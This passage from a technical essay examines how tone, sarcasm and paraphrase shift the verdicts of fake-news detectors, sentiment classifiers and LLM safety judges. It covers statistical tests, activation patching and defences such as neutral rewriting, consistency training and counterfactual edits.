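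Accuracy falls from 174 out of 200 (87%) to 158 (79%). The 168 texts on which the verdict stayed the same say nothing about the direction of the effect. McNemar's test uses only the 32 that flipped. If the rewrites made no difference, a flip from right to wrong would be as likely as one from wrong to right, so the 32 flips should split like coin tosses. The test statistic is

(24 − 8)² / (24 + 8) = 8

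where a value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. With so few flips it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. A split of 24 to 8 or more uneven, in either direction, has a probability of about 0.7%.

Rerun noise fits the coin-toss assumption well because two runs on the same text are interchangeable, so neither is more likely to be correct. But the test misses changes that cancel out. If 20 of the 200 verdicts had gone from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, the statistic would be zero, although a fifth of the verdicts had changed. The flip rate therefore needs its own comparison with the rerun rate. If rerunning the 200 originals changes six verdicts, a rewrite that flips 40 has clearly had an effect beyond rerun noise.

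Someone who tested only for a change in accuracy would find no clear effect of tone in the published counts for Llama on celebrity news. After the negative rewrite, 333 verdicts went from right to wrong and 299 from wrong to right. McNemar's test gives a statistic of 1.8 for that split, and chance alone would produce a value at least that large about 18% of the time. But when the same 632 flips are sorted by label, 571 went from "real" to "fake" and only 61 went the other way, which gives a statistic above 400.

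The test also assumes that the pairs are independent. In the ChatGPT Health study, a patient with suicidal thoughts got a message about crisis help in all 16 responses when the prompt described only symptoms, and in none of 16 when it also included normal laboratory results. Sixteen fair coin tosses would all land the same way about once in 33,000 tries. But all 16 pairs describe the same patient with small variations, so the result is very strong evidence about that case and much weaker evidence about other patients.

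### When tone is good evidence

The most serious objection to the argument is compatible with all four premises. A detector that ignored tone would give fewer correct answers, because fake news is often more emotional than real news. Nokhbeh Zaeem and colleagues found this for negative sentiment in several collections.

This objection is correct about averages, but a classifier can still be relying on a surface cue when that cue is very useful. The objection is only a reason to think the reliance isn't a fault, and whether it is one depends on who controls the cue.

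Suppose that 60% of fake articles use alarmed wording and only 20% of real ones do (these figures are invented). Alarmed wording then multiplies the odds that an article is fake by three. Now let a share r of the people who would have written alarmed fake articles run them through a language model to calm the prose. The multiplier becomes

0.6 × (1 − r) / 0.2 = 3 × (1 − r)

If a third of them do this, the multiplier drops to two. If two-thirds do, it drops to one, and tone no longer helps distinguish real news from fake. Beyond that, alarmed wording is a sign of real news, and a detector trained on the old articles is worse than one that ignores tone.

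Tahmasebi and colleagues argue that language models make sentiment easy to manipulate. The deciding factor is how hard a cue is to change. Rewriting the tone of a false claim costs a fraction of a cent and leaves the lie intact, whereas making the claim true defeats the purpose of the lie. Similarly, a company can replace the word "loss" but still has to report the shortfall.

Patients seeking triage aren't trying to deceive anyone, so their tone may remain useful on average. But tone varies with the person as well as the illness, so someone who always plays things down will get less urgent advice every time they write, even if the classifier does well on average. Neither deception nor this variation between people is a serious problem with sincere customer reviews.

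Ordinary accuracy tests can't show which kind of evidence a classifier uses. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant give the example of a test set where 80% of the safe answers contain an apology. On that set, a judge that recognizes harm and a judge that recognizes apologies would both agree with the human raters most of the time. To tell the two judges apart, someone has to add or remove the apology without changing whether the answer is safe.

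### Tracing a cue word through the layers

All the evidence so far comes from comparing inputs with outputs. Researchers can also change a model's internal vectors while it is running. Misra, Okite and Mihalcea (2026) did this in *Beyond Prompt Heuristics*, a study of child safety published in November.

Researchers gave six models 75 requests for films or series, each with a note that the user is a teenager. They then replaced one harmless phrase in each request with a word that suggests harm, so that "engaging TV series" became "explicit TV series". Another language model judged whether the recommendations were suitable for a teenager. The table shows how often the recommendations were judged unsuitable and in which direction individual verdicts changed.

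| Model | Unsuitable, original | Unsuitable, with "explicit" | Became suitable | Became unsuitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-12B | 85% | 33% | 43 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 59% | 16% | 37 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60% | 45% | 23 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 33% | 91% | 1 | 44 |

Most of the models behaved more safely when the request sounded worse, mainly because they began to refuse. With the original wording, they often recommended series for adults, even though the note about the user's age was the same. Gemini 3 Flash behaved less safely when the request sounded worse, and apparently fulfilled it. By McNemar's test, Claude's split of 23 to 12 could be chance (p = 0.09), while the other three models' splits were statistically significant.

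The swap to an explicit film changes the request as well as its tone. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have reacted to the request being more serious. Both versions required an answer suitable for a teenager.

To find out where in the network the word has its effect, they used activation patching on two open models, Gemma-12B and Qwen3.5-4B. The method works like this:

1. Run the model on the request with "engaging" and on the one with "explicit", and store the vectors that represent the word at each layer.
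2. Run one of the requests again, but at a single layer replace the word's vector with the stored vector from the other request.
3. Let the model finish its answer and judge whether it suits a teenager.
4. Repeat for every layer and in both directions.

Replacing the vector requires both versions to have the same number of tokens, which left 51 pairs. Doing this in an early layer changed how often the answers were unsuitable, in both directions. The effect disappeared before the middle layers. Earlier research links early layers to processing words and later ones to reasoning, so Misra and colleagues conclude that the models' child-safety behaviour may rest partly on associations with single words.

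The experiment supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. At the first layer, replacing the word's vector is almost the same as typing the other word, so an effect there is guaranteed if the word matters at all. In later layers, attention has already copied the information to other tokens, so replacing the vector at the original position comes too late to change the answer. The same pattern could appear in a model that processes the word early and then reasons carefully about teenagers. The patching shows that the word's internal representation causally affects the answer, but not how elaborate the processing in between is.

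Such methods would be more informative about whole rewritten articles, where tone, length and phrasing all change together. One approach is to look for a direction in the space of vectors along which positive and negative texts differ, and then delete that component:

new vector = v − (v · d) × d

Here v is the text's vector, d is the sentiment direction, scaled to length 1, and v · d measures how far v extends along d. If v is (3, 4) and d is (1, 0), removing the component along d leaves (0, 4). If this restores the original verdict, sentiment probably caused the flip. If the flip remains, something else in the rewrite caused it, or the model also stores sentiment elsewhere. The result needs careful interpretation because deleting the tone of a word like "crushing" could also remove information about the symptom it describes. Apparently none of the studies in the comparison table has tried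 this test.

### Emotional requests that change little

Emotional prompts mostly don't disrupt a model's answers, which suggests that tone doesn't influence every judgement it makes. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, put one emotional sentence in front of questions from six standard tests, covering mathematics, medicine, reading and social situations. One angry version of a question about saving money starts with "I can't freaking believe we're even discussing this nonsense!" Accuracy usually stayed close to what it was without the added sentence. Stronger wording ("extremely angry" instead of "angry") made little further difference on medical questions, and sentences written by people had much the same effect as those written by GPT-4o.

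Adding an emotional sentence to school mathematics questions changed the accuracy of four models by at most 1.8 points, whichever of six emotions it expressed. When Zhao and colleagues paraphrased the questions instead, accuracy fell by 1.3 to 7.8 points. This is a good reason to insist on control rewrites, since researchers who reword an entire text to make it emotional could easily mistake the effect of rewording for the effect of emotion.

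A small average change can hide changes in both directions, as it did for Llama. Results varied most on the test of social situations, where the same emotion helped one model and hurt another. Zhao and colleagues also trained a small program to choose an emotion for each question. On all five tests they tried, it did at least as well as a single fixed emotion did on average, which suggests that some of the changes are predictable.

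Some models' accuracy varies much more with tone. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) prefixed 570 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects with text ranging from flattery to threats and ran each version ten times. The table shows each model's accuracy with its worst and best tone.

| Model | Worst tone | Best tone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.3% (threatening) | 81.3% (neutral) | 2.0 points |
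| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% (neutral) | 90.7% (threatening) | 1.3 points |
| GPT-5-nano | 71.2% (threatening) | 82.4% (neutral) | 11.1 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5% (flattering) | 73.0% (polite) | 12.5 points |

Flash Lite gave practically identical answers in all ten runs, so random variation is close to zero and the differences must come from the prefixes. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the 1.3-point difference exceeds the variation between runs but amounts to seven or eight questions. Repeating the same questions can't show whether a threat would also help on other questions. Dobariya and Kumar suggest that tone switches a model between fast and careful reasoning, but they call these specific modes speculative.

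### When the effect is large

Adding an emotional prefix to a mathematics question is unlikely to change a model's answer, because the question stays intact and anger had no particular connection in training with an answer such as 20. Rewriting a news article in a different tone, by contrast, replaces the words that a detector has learned to use to tell real news from fake.

A change to the text that flips a close verdict may not flip a confident one, as with the friend's remark to ChatGPT Health. GPT-5-nano showed a similar pattern. On 50 easier questions, it scored above 99% with each of five tones, from very polite to very rude. On 570 harder ones, its highest and lowest scores across the same tones differed by 4.4 points. Attackers can exploit this by searching for texts close to the boundary between two labels.

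A more capable model helps when the text contains the information needed for the right answer. It can subtract last year's loss from this year's, or infer that six goals are a lot, and so reach its verdict by a wide margin. Capability helps much less when the text lacks the decisive information. This may be why the newest zero-shot fake-news detector was no more stable than older ones when the emotion of political articles changed.

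## Ways to make classifiers follow content instead of tone

The most direct way to stop tone from influencing a verdict is to remove it before the classifier gets the text. Tahmasebi and colleagues, who attacked news detectors by having a language model rewrite articles, built a defence from the same tool. Their detector, AdSent, works in three steps:

1. A language model rewrites every training article in a neutral tone, under instructions not to change any facts.
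2. Llama 3.1 8B trains on the rewrites, which keep the labels of their originals. The prompt asks whether the article is fake or real. The program turns the model's scores for the words "fake" and "real" into probabilities, and training raises the probability of the right one.
3. When a new article arrives, the language model rewrites it as neutral, and the fine-tuned Llama classifies the rewrite.

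AdSent is trained on articles that all have the same tone, so it can't use tone to separate real from fake. It has to rely on some other difference, which isn't necessarily whether the claims are true.

The table shows macro-F1 on neutral versions of the test articles.

| | PolitiFact | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| AdSent | 87.76 | 78.33 |
| SheepDog | 82.98 | 39.63 |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 67.03 | 70.35 |
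| Llama 3.1 8B, zero-shot | 59.33 | 48.70 |

AdSent's lead over SheepDog on PolitiFact amounts to four of the 90 articles. The two detectors score almost the same on the unaltered PolitiFact articles (89.90 and 89.92), so AdSent's training did not visibly lower its score there.

AdSent also did well against a different attack, in which a language model rewrites real news in the style of a tabloid and fake news in the style of CNN or *The New York Times*. It scored 84.4 to 87.7 on the four versions of this test, while SheepDog, whose developers designed it for this attack, scored 79.9 to 82.4.

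It is less clear that neutral training explains AdSent's results, because AdSent uses a model with eight billion parameters, while SheepDog uses the far smaller RoBERTa. Tahmasebi and colleagues don't report results for a Llama fine-tuned on the original articles, which would separate the effect of neutral training from that of model size. They also don't report how AdSent performs under the attack that made real news negative and fake news positive, which lowered RoBERTa's score by 21 points. Neutralizing the articles should undo most of such a change, but it can't restore a quotation that the attacker has altered.

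The main drawback is that every incoming article needs a full rewrite before the detector can start. Tahmasebi and colleagues ran their tone experiments only once because generating and checking long rewrites took so much time.

### Removing sarcasm, and what the rewriter can get wrong

A sentiment classifier needs a different rewrite that removes the irony but keeps the opinion. Bhargava, Radaideh and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Language Nuances on Sentiment Analysis*, tried this on 5,929 tweets about nuclear power, 43% of them sarcastic. Two people had labelled each tweet's sentiment. GPT-3.5 rewrote the tweets without sarcasm, and three open models with about seven billion parameters each (Falcon, Llama 2 and Mistral) classified both versions. The table gives the range of accuracy across these models, which the team fine-tuned on three different sets of tweets.

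| Training tweets | All tweets, original | All tweets, sarcasm removed | Sarcastic tweets only, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, labelled by software | 50.2–52.5% | 67.5–69.5% | 31.3–36.9% |
| General topics | 41.3–48.0% | 47.3–52.6% | 60.2–73.6% |
| Nuclear power, labelled by people, plus altered copies | 76.7–81.9% | 79.3–84.2% | 83.8–86.3% |

Removing sarcasm raised accuracy by 15 to 18 points for the models in the first row. Bhargava and colleagues attribute these models' weakness to a lack of sarcasm in their training data. A sarcasm detector flagged only 4% of the tweets used to train them, compared with 35% of the general tweets.

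The second row is only weak evidence for this. The models trained on general tweets did much better on sarcasm, but their overall accuracy implies that they got only 27% to 31% of the sincere tweets right, which is worse than guessing at random among three labels. Most of the sarcastic tweets were negative, so a model that leaned towards "negative" would produce the same pattern.

The models in the third row trained on about 4,700 of the hand-labelled tweets, plus five copies of each in which a program had changed 10% of the words. With this training, removing sarcasm added less than three points. Labelling a few thousand suitable tweets by hand evidently helped more than rewriting, though the team didn't test how much the altered copies contributed.

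Rewriting also moves the difficulty instead of removing it. To take the sarcasm out of "He is a talented goalkeeper; he let in six goals", GPT-3.5 has to work out that the writer is complaining. If it takes the praise seriously, it may produce "He is a skilled goalkeeper, although he conceded six goals this time", and the classifier then gets a text that really is friendly. Suppose the rewriter interprets 85% of ironic complaints correctly and the classifier labels 95% of plain texts correctly. The share of ironic complaints that end up with the right label is

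0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 81.5%

and a better classifier can't raise it above 85%.

Even a model asked only to paraphrase a text can add its own interpretation. In another experiment, Bhargava and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase unclear tweets. One was a *New York Times* headline saying that Trump's promise of an arms race could set the world on an uncertain path. In the paraphrase, the newspaper "warns" of this. The team counts the extra word as an improvement because it makes the sentiment easier to classify, but GPT-3.5 added it. Llama 3 rated over 98% of the paraphrases as keeping their meaning, so an automatic check may well miss such additions. It would be safer to classify the original as well and have a person review the texts where the two labels differ.

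### Training on several versions of each text

If a classifier is trained on varied wordings, the texts it classifies don't need to be rewritten first once it is in use. Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023) trained SheepDog this way in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*. For each training article, GPT-3.5 wrote one sober version ("neutral" or "objective and professional") and one lurid version ("sensational" or "emotionally triggering"). SheepDog learned to label the original correctly and to give all three versions similar probabilities.

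The penalty for inconsistency uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

divergence = sum over labels of p × log(p / q)

Here p is a label's probability for the original and q is its probability for the rewrite. If SheepDog gives the original a 90% chance of being fake and the lurid version 95%, the divergence is 0.02. If it gives the sober version 40%, the divergence is 0.55, and training pushes the two predictions closer together.

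SheepDog also learns to predict why an article is fake, for example because it lacks credible sources. GPT-3.5 listed these reasons for the training articles. Wu and colleagues tested how much each part of SheepDog contributes by leaving it out. The table shows macro-F1 when real news imitates the *National Enquirer* and fake news imitates CNN. LUN is a collection of political articles in which the fakes are satire, hoaxes and propaganda.

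| | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RoBERTa | 76.17 | 71.00 | 52.47 |
| SheepDog without the rewrites | 76.71 | 70.98 | 53.27 |
| SheepDog without the reasons | 80.73 | 73.74 | 84.83 |
| SheepDog | 80.99 | 74.45 | 85.63 |

The rewrites account for nearly all of the improvement. SheepDog was also at least as good as RoBERTa on unaltered articles, scoring 93.04 on LUN against RoBERTa's 82.12. The LUN test articles come from publishers that don't appear in the training data, so a detector that has learned particular websites' house styles is at a disadvantage there even without an attack.

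GPT-3.5 wrote both the training versions and the disguised test articles, however. SheepDog may partly have learned to cope with GPT-3.5's way of rewriting.

### Why robustness may not carry over

SheepDog labeled nearly all of the neutral GossipCop articles "fake". Its macro-F1 on them was 39.63, close to the 33.3 that a program would get by always giving that answer. Tahmasebi and colleagues conclude that robustness to style doesn't fully transfer to sentiment.

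That can't be the whole explanation, since SheepDog's training included neutral versions. A general bias against machine-written prose doesn't explain it either, because SheepDog still scored 70.64 on GossipCop when the real articles were negative rewrites and the fake ones were positive rewrites. A result this extreme is worth replicating before anyone theorizes about it.

Consistency training will probably transfer only partly to kinds of rewrite it did not include. Suppose a classifier computes its score as w · v, where w is its learned weights and v is the text's vector. A rewrite that moves the vector by d changes the score by w · d, and consistency training pushes this product towards zero only for the kinds of rewrite it includes. If w = (0, 2), a rewrite that moves the vector by (1, 0) leaves the score unchanged, but one that moves it by (0.6, 0.8) changes the score by 1.6. Developers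 therefore have to test a remedy on rewrites made by a different model, with different instructions, from those used in training.

### Edits that change the right answer

An older method does the reverse of a tone rewrite, changing a text's correct label while keeping as much of the wording as possible. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid people to edit film reviews so that positive reviews became negative and negative ones became positive, with no unnecessary changes. The unchanged words then appear equally often under both labels, so a classifier can't use them to predict the label. Before the edits, simple classifiers had learned that "romantic" suggests a good review and "horror" a bad one.

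A BERT model trained on 3,400 original reviews classified 90.2% of original test reviews and 86.1% of edited ones correctly. When half of the 3,400 training reviews were edited ones, accuracy fell slightly to 88.5% on original reviews but rose to 95.1% on edited ones. It also improved on texts from other sources, for example from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews. The edits cost 65 cents each, and the whole project, which included a second task, cost $10,778. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) later had a language model make larger, more natural edits, which worked better than handmade ones in some settings.

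Some editors in Kaushik and colleagues' study made reviews negative by adding sarcasm. One put "deep" and "realistic" in quotation marks and added "(who are they kidding?)". The paper doesn't report separate results for sarcastic edits.

Minimal edits can even make irony harder to recognize. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) shows mathematically how training on edited examples falls short when editors change only some of the features that determine the label. Say an editor turns "The soup was awful and took an hour" into "The soup was superb and took an hour". The long wait now appears under both labels, so the classifier learns to ignore it, even in reviews where it would reveal sarcasm. To teach irony, an editor can instead keep the praise and change the fact, turning "The talented goalkeeper let in six goals" into "The talented goalkeeper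 saved six shots".

The same danger applies to financial classifiers. tommijohnsen reports that Leippold and Can Turetken propose training them on the paraphrases that misled them, combining models of different designs, or converting every sentence to a standard form before classifying it. tommijohnsen considers the first two feasible today but doubts that financial language has a standard form, and gives no measured results for any of the three. Training only on paraphrases would reward FinBERT for keeping its label, which it already does too often. Cioboata and Bildea found that its label usually stayed the same when they swapped "profit" for "loss". The training set should therefore also include such reversals, with their new labels.

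### Asking what the writer means

With a general language model, one can change the prompt instead of the training. *Pragmatic Metacognitive Prompting Improves LLM Performance on Sarcasm Detection* (Lee, Fong and colleagues, 2024) splits the task into two requests. In the first, the model summarizes the text and answers six questions about it: what it implies, what it assumes, what the speaker wants to achieve, whether its tone is positive or negative, whether the speaker is pretending, and how the literal and implied meanings differ. In the second, the model reviews this analysis and decides whether the text is sarcastic. The table compares the accuracy of this method with that of a simple prompt.

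| | Tweets, simple | Tweets, six questions | TV dialogue, simple | TV dialogue, six questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 86.7% | 67.2% | 79.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.1% | 81.5% | 74.8% | 72.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 49.4% | 78.2% | 54.6% | 53.5% |

The gains are large for GPT-4o, but the other two models did slightly worse on the dialogue. Simply telling GPT-4o to reason step by step lowered its accuracy on both collections, so the particular questions seem to matter.

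Schmitt, Schwerk and Lempert (2026) also got mixed results from step-by-step reasoning in *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models*. It raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's F1 score for irony in tweets by 46%, to 0.60, but from a weak baseline. With the simple prompt, Gemini had labeled almost everything ironic and correctly identified only 6% of the sincere tweets. With reasoning it identified 38%, so it still mislabeled most of them.

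GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with reasoning than without. Prompting a model to look for hidden meaning can lead it to find some that isn't there. For example, one tweet called it "kind of amazing" that the Denver basketball team had got two good players in exchange for one. GPT-4o-mini correctly labelled the tweet sincere with the simple prompt, but with reasoning it treated the gap between the players' values as possibly ironic and changed its answer.

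These studies mostly measure whether a model notices irony, which is only part of what a moderator needs. In the Turkish test of sarcastic hate speech, 47% of the sarcastic entries were hateful, compared with 55% of the literal ones, so knowing that an entry is sarcastic is little help in deciding whether to remove it. The model has to use the sarcasm to work out what the entry claims. Metin and Keküllüoğlu cite work by Frenda, Patti and Rosso in which information about irony improved the detection of abusive posts. Metin and Keküllüoğlu suggest adding signals from sarcasm detection to hate speech classifiers or training one model to detect both sarcasm and hate speech. They tested neither idea. GPT-4.1 raised many false alarms on harmless sarcasm, so it would be worth checking that such a model doesn't treat sarcasm itself as a sign of hate.

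Instructing a model to judge only the content may not stop tone from affecting its safety ratings. In Khaybullina's financial experiment, a cheerful comment moved small models' forecasts even when they were told that it added no facts.

Showing a classifier an example may work better than giving it an instruction. The rating prompt that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant used contains two worked examples, one of which compares an answer with a wordier version of itself and gives "Tie" as the correct verdict. When the judges compared two models' answers, extra wordiness changed the share of wins by less than 2.5 points, while an apology, for which the prompt had no example, changed it by up to 15. This may be a coincidence, but adding an example with an apology would be an easy way to check. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also suggest, but didn't test, step-by-step reasoning and narrower questions, such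 as whether an answer contains misinformation.

### Letting several models vote

Asking one model the same question several times helps only if its mistakes vary. Schmitt and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini classify each text three times and took the majority answer. This tripled the number of requests, and on film reviews it did worse than asking once with a simple prompt because the model often repeated the same mistake.

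Different models may make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong 20% of the time, independently, their majority vote is wrong 10.4% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, it is still wrong 20% of the time.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested three panels of safety judges, each deciding by majority vote. One contained the larger model from each of five families, and another contained the smaller ones. They picked the third by hand, choosing Command R Plus because it was generally robust to irrelevant features and adding Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which agreed well with human raters. Those two also tended to prefer opposite positions, with Claude favoring the second answer and Llama the first. The hand-picked panel was the most robust, but apologies and the order of the answers still affected it.

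The members' individual results suggest why. An apology moved all three in the same direction, by 1, 4 and 6 points, so there was no opposing bias to cancel it. Two members, including Command R Plus, favoured the first answer and outvoted Claude. The researchers chose the members using the same data they tested the panel on, so the panel might do worse on new answers.

The panels agreed with human raters on 70% or 71% of the pairs, no better than Llama 3 70B alone at 71%. Their benefit was therefore robustness, but each rating required running three to five models.

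Shared mistakes would also limit a panel of hate-speech classifiers. All four of Metin and Keküllüoğlu's fine-tuned set-ups missed the same 41 of the 94 sarcastic hateful entries, and GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 flagged the same 46 of the 107 harmless sarcastic entries as hateful. A mixed panel might do better, since the fine-tuned and general models make opposite mistakes.

### Keeping the tone that the task needs

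AdSent's method suits fake news because an article's tone doesn't make it true or false. Applied to customer reviews, the method would remove the opinion the classifier has to detect. A neutral version of "The lunch was dreadful" would no longer tell the restaurant what the customer thought. Kaushik and colleagues point out that opinions matter more than stated facts in sentiment analysis, whereas facts matter more when a classifier has to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

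As with FinBERT, a developer should test any of these remedies on two kinds of changes to the text. Some should be rewrites that leave the correct label the same, such as making a plain complaint ironic. Others should be small edits that change the correct label, such as replacing "dreadful" with "delicious" in a sincere review.
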